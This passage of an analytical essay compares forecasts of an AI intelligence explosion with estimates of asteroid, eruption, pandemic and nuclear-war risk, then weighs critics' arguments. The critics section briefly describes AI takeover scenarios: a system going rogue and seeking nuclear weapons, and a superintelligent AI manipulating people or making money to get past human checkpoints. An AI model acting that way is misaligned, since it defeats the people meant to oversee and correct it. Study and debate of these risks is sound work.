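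The most important prediction for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this speedup was behind the scenario's schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic. That estimate is partly a subjective judgment, which makes this prediction one of the hardest to grade.

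The group's forecasts have shifted a lot. In December 2025 its new model put superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Seven months later the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Not all of these changes came from new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that fixing errors and weaknesses in the original model moved one median from August 2027 to November 2029.

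So far, events have tested only the part of *AI 2027* that leads up to the explosion, which the scenario places in 2027. Good predictions of revenue and benchmark scores don't show that the scenario is right about what happens after AI takes over the research. The wider record of underestimates doesn't show this either. If forecasters underestimate how quickly AI gains abilities, AI will probably be able to do AI research earlier than they think, but whether progress then accelerates depends on r and on bottlenecks such as compute. No past forecast has tested anyone's judgment about those.

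### What agreement is worth

Experts' judgment is most reliable when they have made many similar predictions and learned from the results, which nobody has been able to do for an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters held the same range of views as everyone else, so relying on them would not narrow the disagreement.

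Agreement among experts is also less informative when they rely on the same evidence. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + 0.5 × (n − 1)) independent experts. For 25 experts that is 1.9, and for 2,778 it is still just under two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably substantial. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both revised their forecasts in response to the findings on Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, so counting both new forecasts partly counts the same evidence twice.

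The experts' reasons are more useful than a tally of their opinions. If a researcher says that AI still can't tell good ideas from bad ones, others can test that claim. METR's pilot also asked participants what would change their minds. The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled when they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, and researchers can check whether AI has reached that level without waiting for an intelligence explosion.

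## How the risks from asteroids, eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war are known

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an intelligence explosion against past cases. People can forecast some physical hazards much better. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids near Earth and can calculate where they will be for the next century. Other hazards are harder to estimate from records and physics. Physicists understand in detail what a nuclear weapon does, but estimates of the chance that anyone will start a nuclear war rest largely on judgement.

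### Asteroids

The Moon has no weather to wear its craters away, so geologists can count the craters on a surface of known age and work out how often objects of each size have hit. An asteroid 1 km across leaves a lunar crater about 20 km wide. Craters that big are rare on young surfaces, so researchers have to count them on very old ones, and the asteroids that made those craters may have been different from today's.

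Telescopes provide a separate estimate. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, used a survey that detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. They calculated how likely the survey was to detect an object of a given brightness and orbit, and corrected for the objects it would have missed. A small shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so they used infrared measurements of 428 objects, which depend much less on how shiny an object is, to help convert brightness into size.

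Nesvorný and colleagues estimated that there are about 830 near-Earth objects larger than 1 km, give or take 60. Each has slightly less than a 0.2% chance of hitting Earth in a million years, so one of them hits about every 640,000 years. Objects larger than 140 metres, which could devastate a region, hit about every 20,000 years. The number of lunar craters implied by these impact rates falls between two standard crater counts. The model fits the evidence less well for small objects. It predicts that a 10-metre object hits Earth about every 40 years, while observations of fireballs imply one every ten.

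The long-run average overstates the present risk from large asteroids, because astronomers know where most of them are going. By August 2025 they had found 874 larger than 1 km and thought about 50 were still undiscovered, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). None of those found is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%. One impact every 640,000 years is a chance of 1 in 6,400 per century, and the undiscovered asteroids' 5% share of that is roughly 1 in 120,000. This estimate excludes comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers often discover only a year or two before they arrive.

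The search for smaller asteroids is far from complete. NASA counted 11,373 larger than 140 metres and estimated that 14,000 remained to be found. In February 2026 its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that NASA had located about 40% of all asteroids in this size range (The Washington Times, 2026). ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* puts the share at about 30% for those between 100 and 300 metres. Astronomers can estimate an average impact rate for the undiscovered asteroids, but they don't know their individual orbits.

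### The case of 2024 YR4

Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can replace the average rate with a probability for that particular object. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, was first reported from a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* (2025). Newly discovered asteroids quite often have a small chance of hitting Earth, and it usually falls to zero within days (The Space Review, 2025). For 2024 YR4 it rose instead, and by late January 2025 the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 was above 1%.

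The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% the day after. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the final figure as 0.004%.

Better observations caused both the rise and the collapse in the estimated chance of impact. A few weeks of observations fix an orbit only roughly, so the asteroid could be anywhere along a long stretch of space on the day of the possible impact. Suppose the stretch is 800,000 km long and includes Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide. If every position along it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 13,000 ÷ 800,000, or 1.6%. Suppose more observations then shorten the stretch to 420,000 km. If Earth is still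 inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. When further observations shorten the stretch again and Earth falls outside it, the chance drops almost to zero.

The 3.1% wasn't a mistake, even though the asteroid will miss Earth. If astronomers calculate such odds correctly, about one in 32 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact should hit. The chance of 2024 YR4 hitting the Moon also rose, from 0.8% to about 4%, before the asteroid became too faint to follow. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out a lunar impact. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), the asteroid will pass more than 20,000 km away.

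### Very large eruptions

Volcanologists estimate the likelihood of a great eruption mostly from the ash and rock that earlier ones left behind. A magnitude 8 eruption, or super-eruption, throws out at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that one happens about every 17,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,200 to 48,000. That makes the chance of a super-eruption in the next century about 0.6%, with a range from 0.2% to 1.9%.

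Earlier estimates were much lower. A table in Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) gives two published figures for eruptions of roughly this size, one every 17,000 years and one every 1.1 million years, which differ by a factor of about 65.

Rougier and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work mainly to how they handled two faults in the record. One is that eruptions are missing. Their database lists 1,379 eruptions in the past 100,000 years, with fewer the further back it goes. It is much more likely that erosion and later deposits have hidden older eruptions than that volcanoes have become far more active. For most sizes of eruption, the team therefore used only the last couple of thousand years or less, when the record seems complete. They went back 100,000 years only for the very largest. They judged by eye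 where the complete part of the record begins.

The other fault is rounding. For 163 eruptions, someone had entered a whole number from an older scale, such as 6, as magnitude 6.0. The true value could have been as high as 6.9, which would mean the eruption released nearly eight times as much material.

Antarctic ice offers a partial check, because sulphur from large eruptions spreads through the upper atmosphere and falls with the snow. *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) counts 75 sulphur layers in one ice core that correspond to eruptions of about magnitude 7 or more. That is an average of one every 2,700 years, and the rate is fairly constant, which supports using past frequency to predict future eruptions. But sulphur is only a rough guide to an eruption's size. The eruptions of Rinjani in 1257 and Tambora in 1815 both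 had a magnitude of 7.0, but Rinjani released about twice as much sulphur dioxide.

### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a record of epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. Among the worst epidemics, those ten times as intense were only about five times as rare. The results imply roughly a 2% chance each year of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. They also warned that the annual chance of an extreme epidemic could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases.

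The method works best for sizes that the record contains. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so the curve is based on real cases up to about that level and is an extrapolation beyond it. Duke University's press release on the study reported a further calculation that a pandemic able to wipe out all human life was statistically likely within 12,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 12,000 every year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 17 million chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. Something must make pandemics that large rarer than the curve implies. For example, isolated groups escape infection, and some people resist almost any disease.

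No known pandemic has come from an engineered pathogen, and the record of natural pandemics is a poor guide to what such a pathogen might do. Natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill, while a person designing a weapon could try to combine traits that rarely occur together and release the result in many cities at once.

When a type of disaster has no past cases, researchers multiply the probabilities of the separate steps that would lead to it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two attempts to estimate the risk from laboratory research that alters influenza viruses. Both multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then escapes and starts a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.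 Because they used the same model, the whole difference came from the numbers they put into it.

### Nuclear war

Data from two bombings and more than 2,000 test explosions let physicists predict the blast, heat and radiation from a bomb of a given size quite accurately, but don't help them estimate the probability of a nuclear war. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945, when only one side had them, so there is no base rate for nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

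One way to estimate the risk of a disaster is to use a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For an accidental nuclear war, these might include a false alarm, officials who believe it, and a leader who orders a launch before anyone finds the error. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate for accidental war between the United States and Russia with a 90% confidence interval of 0.001% to 7% a year. Over 50 years, that range becomes a 0.05% to 97% chance of war.

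The years without nuclear war narrow the range a little. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the risk had been 7% in each year since, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war would have been only 0.4%. At 1% a year, it would have been 46%, and at 0.001%, almost 100%. So the record makes the highest figures hard to believe, at least as an average over the whole period, but it provides little evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.001%.

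Near misses provide more information, though it is hard to extract. For asteroids, geometry gives the approximate chance of a hit. NASA reported that 172 asteroids passed closer than the Moon in the year to August 2025. Earth's cross-section is about 1/3,600 of the area of a circle reaching out to the Moon, so about one in 3,600 asteroids that come this close should hit, or slightly more because Earth's gravity pulls them in. No similar calculation gives the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, and someone who thinks they were 1% has no measurement to prove him wrong. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk by multiplying figures for four steps that might lead from such a crisis to war. Beard and colleagues also point out that he openly chose his evidence so as not to seem alarmist.

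The effects of nuclear war beyond the explosions themselves are also uncertain. In a nuclear winter, burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the effects from weapons to fires, smoke, climate and food supply. It finds large gaps in knowledge along the way, including how much material would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to stay up. The report doesn't estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

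Estimates of famine after a nuclear war depend heavily on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which researchers dispute. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. A Los Alamos National Laboratory team led by Jon Reisner had earlier modelled the fires from a regional war and found that far less soot would rise that high. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with relatively little to burn. Smoke from large forest fires has occasionally risen high enough to stay up for months, which provides some data, but there are no measurements of smoke from a hundred modern cities burning.

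### Killing many people and ending humanity

Even the estimate of 5 billion deaths leaves about 3 billion survivors. That many deaths would be the worst catastrophe in history, but wouldn't by themselves end humanity. There is often good evidence that a hazard can kill a large share of the population, but the evidence that it could kill everyone is nearly always much weaker, because extinction would depend on what the survivors did afterwards.

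For natural hazards, humanity's own survival sets a limit on the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant annual extinction rate, μ, so that

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.72. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million. Since humans have survived that long, such a high rate is very hard to believe. The table shows how the limit changes with the starting point and with how unlikely a survival one is willing to accept.

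| Track record of survival | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (similar fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (all species of the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. They also cover natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because humanity has survived those too.

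The calculation could underestimate the risk because only survivors can do it. Perhaps the risk has always been high, and today's scientists descend from people who were extremely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that lucky survivors in a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed science quickly, so they would look back on a short history. In their simplest model, allowing for survivorship bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if a species almost always needs close to 200,000 years to develop science, which they consider implausible. The limits also fit the fossil record, which suggests that species related to humans typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years.

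The same reasoning applies to single hazards. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about a dozen. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago was the largest in the past 2 million years, yet people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it. If each super-eruption had a one in five chance of ending humanity, humans would have had only about a 7% chance of surviving all twelve. Super-eruptions can still kill vast numbers of people, and farming societies may be more vulnerable than hunter-gatherers were.

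Asteroids are a realistic extinction worry only at sizes well above 1 km. The table in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives a 1994 estimate of one impact by an asteroid larger than 5 km every 6 million years. Nesvorný and colleagues now put the rate at about one every 33 million years.

The survival argument covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen, so it sets no upper limit on the risk from nuclear war or engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think these are probably more dangerous than all the natural risks together. As an illustration, they suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. Combined with Kennedy's odds, this gives a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But 1962 was not a typical year. Their conclusion may well be right, but it is based on judgement rather than the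 kind of fossil evidence they used to limit the natural risks.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The risk from a hazard can sometimes be calculated even if it has never happened. In 1942, while American physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If the energy released by fusion heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet. There were no past cases to count, and a full-scale experiment would be disastrous if the fear was justified.

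Hans Bethe soon concluded that the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a report dated a year after the first explosions. They asked whether very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiating it away. Physicists already knew most of what they needed:

- the composition and density of the air
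- the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei fuse, which follows from the masses of the nuclei
- the rate at which hot electrons radiate energy, which follows from well-tested theory

They did not know how readily colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, with losses about 1.6 times the gains, at temperatures far beyond what any bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air. A further cooling effect would widen the margin there.

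This kind of argument is strong because it requires only a safe upper limit for the unknown quantity, not an exact value. It can still fail if it leaves out a process that matters. Teller and his colleagues recommended more work because the argument was complicated and they had little experimental data. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected six because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as almost inert.

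Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and whether AI could sustain its own feedback loop both depend on whether each round produces enough to drive the next. Physicists could use known laws and measured quantities to calculate an upper limit on the strength of the reaction in air. Nobody has found a comparable limit for r, the returns to research effort.

### From measured to judged

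The table shows how much the precision of these probabilities varies. The last column divides the highest published value by the lowest.

| Event | Published estimates | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid larger than 1 km hits Earth | every 570,000 to 660,000 years | 1.2 |
| Asteroid larger than 140 metres hits Earth | every 19,000 to 24,000 years | 1.3 |
| Super-eruption | every 5,200 to 48,000 years | 9 |
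| Accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.001% to 7% a year | 7,000 |
| Pandemic from research on altered influenza viruses | two estimates from the same model | over 10 million |

The comparison is rough because some ranges are statistical intervals and others show the spread between different models' or authors' estimates. Even the narrowest range may be too narrow, since an earlier model gave an interval of about 750,000 years between impacts of 1 km asteroids, which is outside the range in the first row. But differences in method can't explain why the values in the last column range from 1.2 to over ten million.

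Some "known physical risks" are therefore better known than others. Large asteroids are the best known, because astronomers measure their orbits one by one. Eruptions and natural pandemics come next, with incomplete records that researchers have to correct and extend. People mostly estimate the probabilities of nuclear war and engineered pandemics by judgment, even where the physics and biology behind their effects are solid. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources in their review of such estimates, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument.

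A risk can be large even when estimates of it vary widely. Rowe and Beard argue that if estimates for nuclear war span a range like 0.001% to 7%, the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to it than to risks known to be much lower. They warn that policymakers may see such a range and conclude that experts know too little for anyone to act on.

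## The critics' comparison with physical hazards, and the replies

Critics have compared AI with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war to support different claims. Some say that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Others say that such a catastrophe is less likely or less urgent than the physical hazards, or that talking about it distracts people from harms AI already causes. The first claim conflicts with the claim that an AI catastrophe is less likely, because that comparison requires some estimate of its probability.

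Most of these critics write about human extinction caused by AI. A FOOM is only one way that might happen, so their arguments only partly apply to it.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Their reason is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people, for example by stopping companies from publishing their models, owes those people a justification, and that an estimate can't justify anything unless somebody can explain where it came from.

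An estimate of the risk might come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and might get an answer 20% higher or lower with a different set of records. Political events are harder to estimate because it is less clear which cases are similar. No country had left the euro by 2015, so someone forecasting whether Greece would leave could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction through AI, people have proposed counting animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

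Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much compute a human-level system needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids, and the assumptions don't help at all with the question of control.

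Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that they look like zero on the published graph.

A forecaster's good track record can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other reports the same numbers but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, each would have to make around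 a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or around a trillion under another.

This calculation is about very small probabilities, though, and some of the disputed numbers aren't small. If someone gives a 12% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, and 12% is right each time, the chance that none of them happens is only about 1 in 600. So a track record can expose people who routinely assign 12% to negligible risks, but it can't show that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI.

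Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. They then say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it.

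Another reader noticed a further difference from asteroids. Astronomers can work out the chance of an impact if people do nothing, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build the AI, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

The argument is partly right about FOOM, because we have no past cases and no theory that yields a probability. But researchers can at least model the feedback loop and roughly measure parts of it. They have nothing as concrete for estimating the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

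A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, because calling a risk "not urgent" is also an estimate, only a less clear one. Numbers also let people track changes of opinion. In mid-December 2021, when commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and to 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

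This is a reasonable example of a useful forecast about an event without an obvious set of past cases. But those forecasters could read reports of troops gathering at the border, and they learned within three months whether they were right. People forecasting FOOM have neither advantage, although people forecasting what AI will be able to do next year have both.

According to a 2026 argument, people might never agree about an unprecedented catastrophe, even if they reason perfectly. Two astronomers who start with different opinions about an asteroid soon agree, because each new observation fits some orbits better than others. But if a theory that predicts an AI catastrophe and a rival theory predict the same events until the catastrophe, nothing people observe before then should change their minds, whether they first put its probability at 50% or 1%. News that an AI has found thousands of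 security flaws might even drive them further apart, because one person sees a dangerous hacker and the other sees a good way to repair software.

One critic objected that people already know enough about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. But more knowledge helps only where the rival theories predict different evidence.

The proposed remedy is to find events that would have to come before a catastrophe and agree in advance on what each would mean. This is easier for FOOM than for extinction, because believers and sceptics already disagree about what will happen once AI does nearly all AI research. A FOOM with a sharp threshold is the hard case, because it might produce no such evidence until it had started.

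### Whether the physical hazards are more urgent

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, were among those who signed it. Much of the criticism was a response to this statement.

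The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter published the following week, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. After talking to people who disagreed, as he had promised to do, he complained in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that their arguments amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not refute them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out.

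Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, also tried to put a number on the risk over the next hundred years. He multiplied his estimates for three steps:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
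- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting access to nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The result is 1 in 10 million. Ng meant the calculation to illustrate the method and wanted government agencies to do it properly, though he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

Ng's figure is only as reliable as the three guesses behind it. If the guesses were 1 in 100, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, it would be 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times as high. A FOOM would also change the estimate for the other AI systems, because they could hardly stop a system far more capable than themselves. The figure therefore depends on the assumption that a FOOM is very unlikely, and can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

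In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause extinction, but consider it too unlikely to rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, so an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy itself. That would change only if machines ran the entire supply chain, from the mines to the data centres, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. People would see each step towards such an economy, and any decision to let AI control weapons of mass destruction, and could intervene.

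In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that people could rely on these checkpoints once a superintelligent AI existed, because it might make money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it. They note that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was himself warning about existential risk from AI, though mainly from malicious use.

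The disagreement depends partly on speed. If AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, people can watch for each checkpoint and decide what to do. In a FOOM they might have only months, and might not realise that they were deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI. But better software alone wouldn't build mines or power stations, so some of the physical checkpoints would remain.

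Richards and colleagues also mention asteroids, but as an example of a low priority. Large impacts have happened before, but governments spend relatively little on preventing another because it is so improbable. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means that a well-documented hazard isn't necessarily urgent.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case in 2018. People have limited resources, brainpower and capacity for worry, he wrote, and worrying about exotic scenarios makes them take climate change and nuclear war less seriously. He compared the fear of AI to the Y2K bug, the prediction that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The world spent about $100 billion on preparing, and many countries that did not prepare had no problems either. He argued that false alarms can also lead to deaths, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government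 justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

Pinker is also sceptical of probabilities for rare events of any kind. He thinks they measure the assessor's confidence, even when researchers calculate them from the record of past wars. That applies to estimates for nuclear war too, yet he calls nuclear war a real and unsolved threat. He must have another reason for taking it seriously, presumably that the weapons exist and countries have come close to using them.

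In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker rejects "foom". He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, one subject at a time, so intelligence isn't a substance an AI can keep adding to itself. He also quotes Naam's point that an AI with a better chip design would still need a factory to make the chip. Both are good arguments against a rise to superhuman ability at everything within days. They apply less to software improvements, which an AI can often test by running the code. Pinker's observation that there were "no signs of foom" was based on systems that could do little outside the task they were built for, and AI has since become far more general.

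El Louadi ranks only AI risks, not physical hazards, but he applies a similar standard. He calls job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power "observable" risks, and the misalignment of superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement "speculative" ones. Misalignment here means that the AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want. He lists the current impact of both speculative risks as "none observed". He also thinks people can do almost nothing useful about them yet, because nobody can design controls for a system that doesn't exist.

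His categories are less distinct than they look. His evidence for job losses, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", is a projection, not a count. By his standard, a nuclear exchange between two countries would also be speculative. Knowing which risks people have observed is useful, but it doesn't show which are largest.

A risk's urgency is separate from its size. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic and that the war in Ukraine had increased the danger of nuclear war. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argued similarly in 2025 that policymakers should spend most of their time on more pressing AI risks for now, but will need measures to protect human safety as AI approaches human-level intelligence. On that view, the urgency depends on how close human-level AI is, and AI has advanced a great deal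 since then.

### When better evidence shows a smaller risk

Good evidence about a hazard may show that it is small. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid larger than 1 km will hit Earth this century is about 1 in 120,000, and such an impact probably wouldn't kill everyone. Anyone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a FOOM will cause extinction this century should worry about it more than about asteroids, even if they trust the asteroid figure far more. They still need a reason for that estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that they don't have one.

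Some of the physical hazards also have no base rate, including a nuclear exchange between two countries and a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. If that were enough to dismiss a risk, people would have to dismiss these too. The critics can fairly answer that the mechanisms of these hazards are known. Thousands of nuclear weapons exist and work, whereas nobody has shown that AI can sustain its own improvement. This is a good reason to be more confident that a nuclear war is possible than that a FOOM is, but it doesn't establish the probability of either.

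In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues against waiting for a first case. Airlines and hospitals can turn lessons from accidents into checklists, but nobody can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. His rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

The philosopher's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the seals six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued against it for hours. Managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

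Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Ng's illustrative estimate for a century is also one in 10 million. A chance per flight isn't the same as a chance per century, but the coincidence suggests that they disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

One objection is that anyone could then demand action by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that the warnings about AI come from leading researchers and that their probabilities are far from tiny. This again raises the question of where those probabilities come from. His rule justifies investigating a warning before dismissing it, which requires much less evidence than banning a technology. The rule applies to FOOM only if the result would be irreversible, and a company might still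 control its AI after a very fast rise in capability.

### Whether the subject distracts from present harms

Several critics think that talk of an AI apocalypse is itself harmful. El Louadi argues that it diverts money and political attention and helps the biggest companies present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws each year. Ng reports that some high school students are apprehensive about AI because they don't want to be part of something that might cause human extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind existential AI risk in *AI going rogue?* and also conclude that speculation makes it harder to regulate present harms.

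Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They registered their predictions in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

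As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and the p-values in the table account for the many comparisons that Hoes and Gilardi made.

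| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
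| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only drop was in the second study's impact ratings, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

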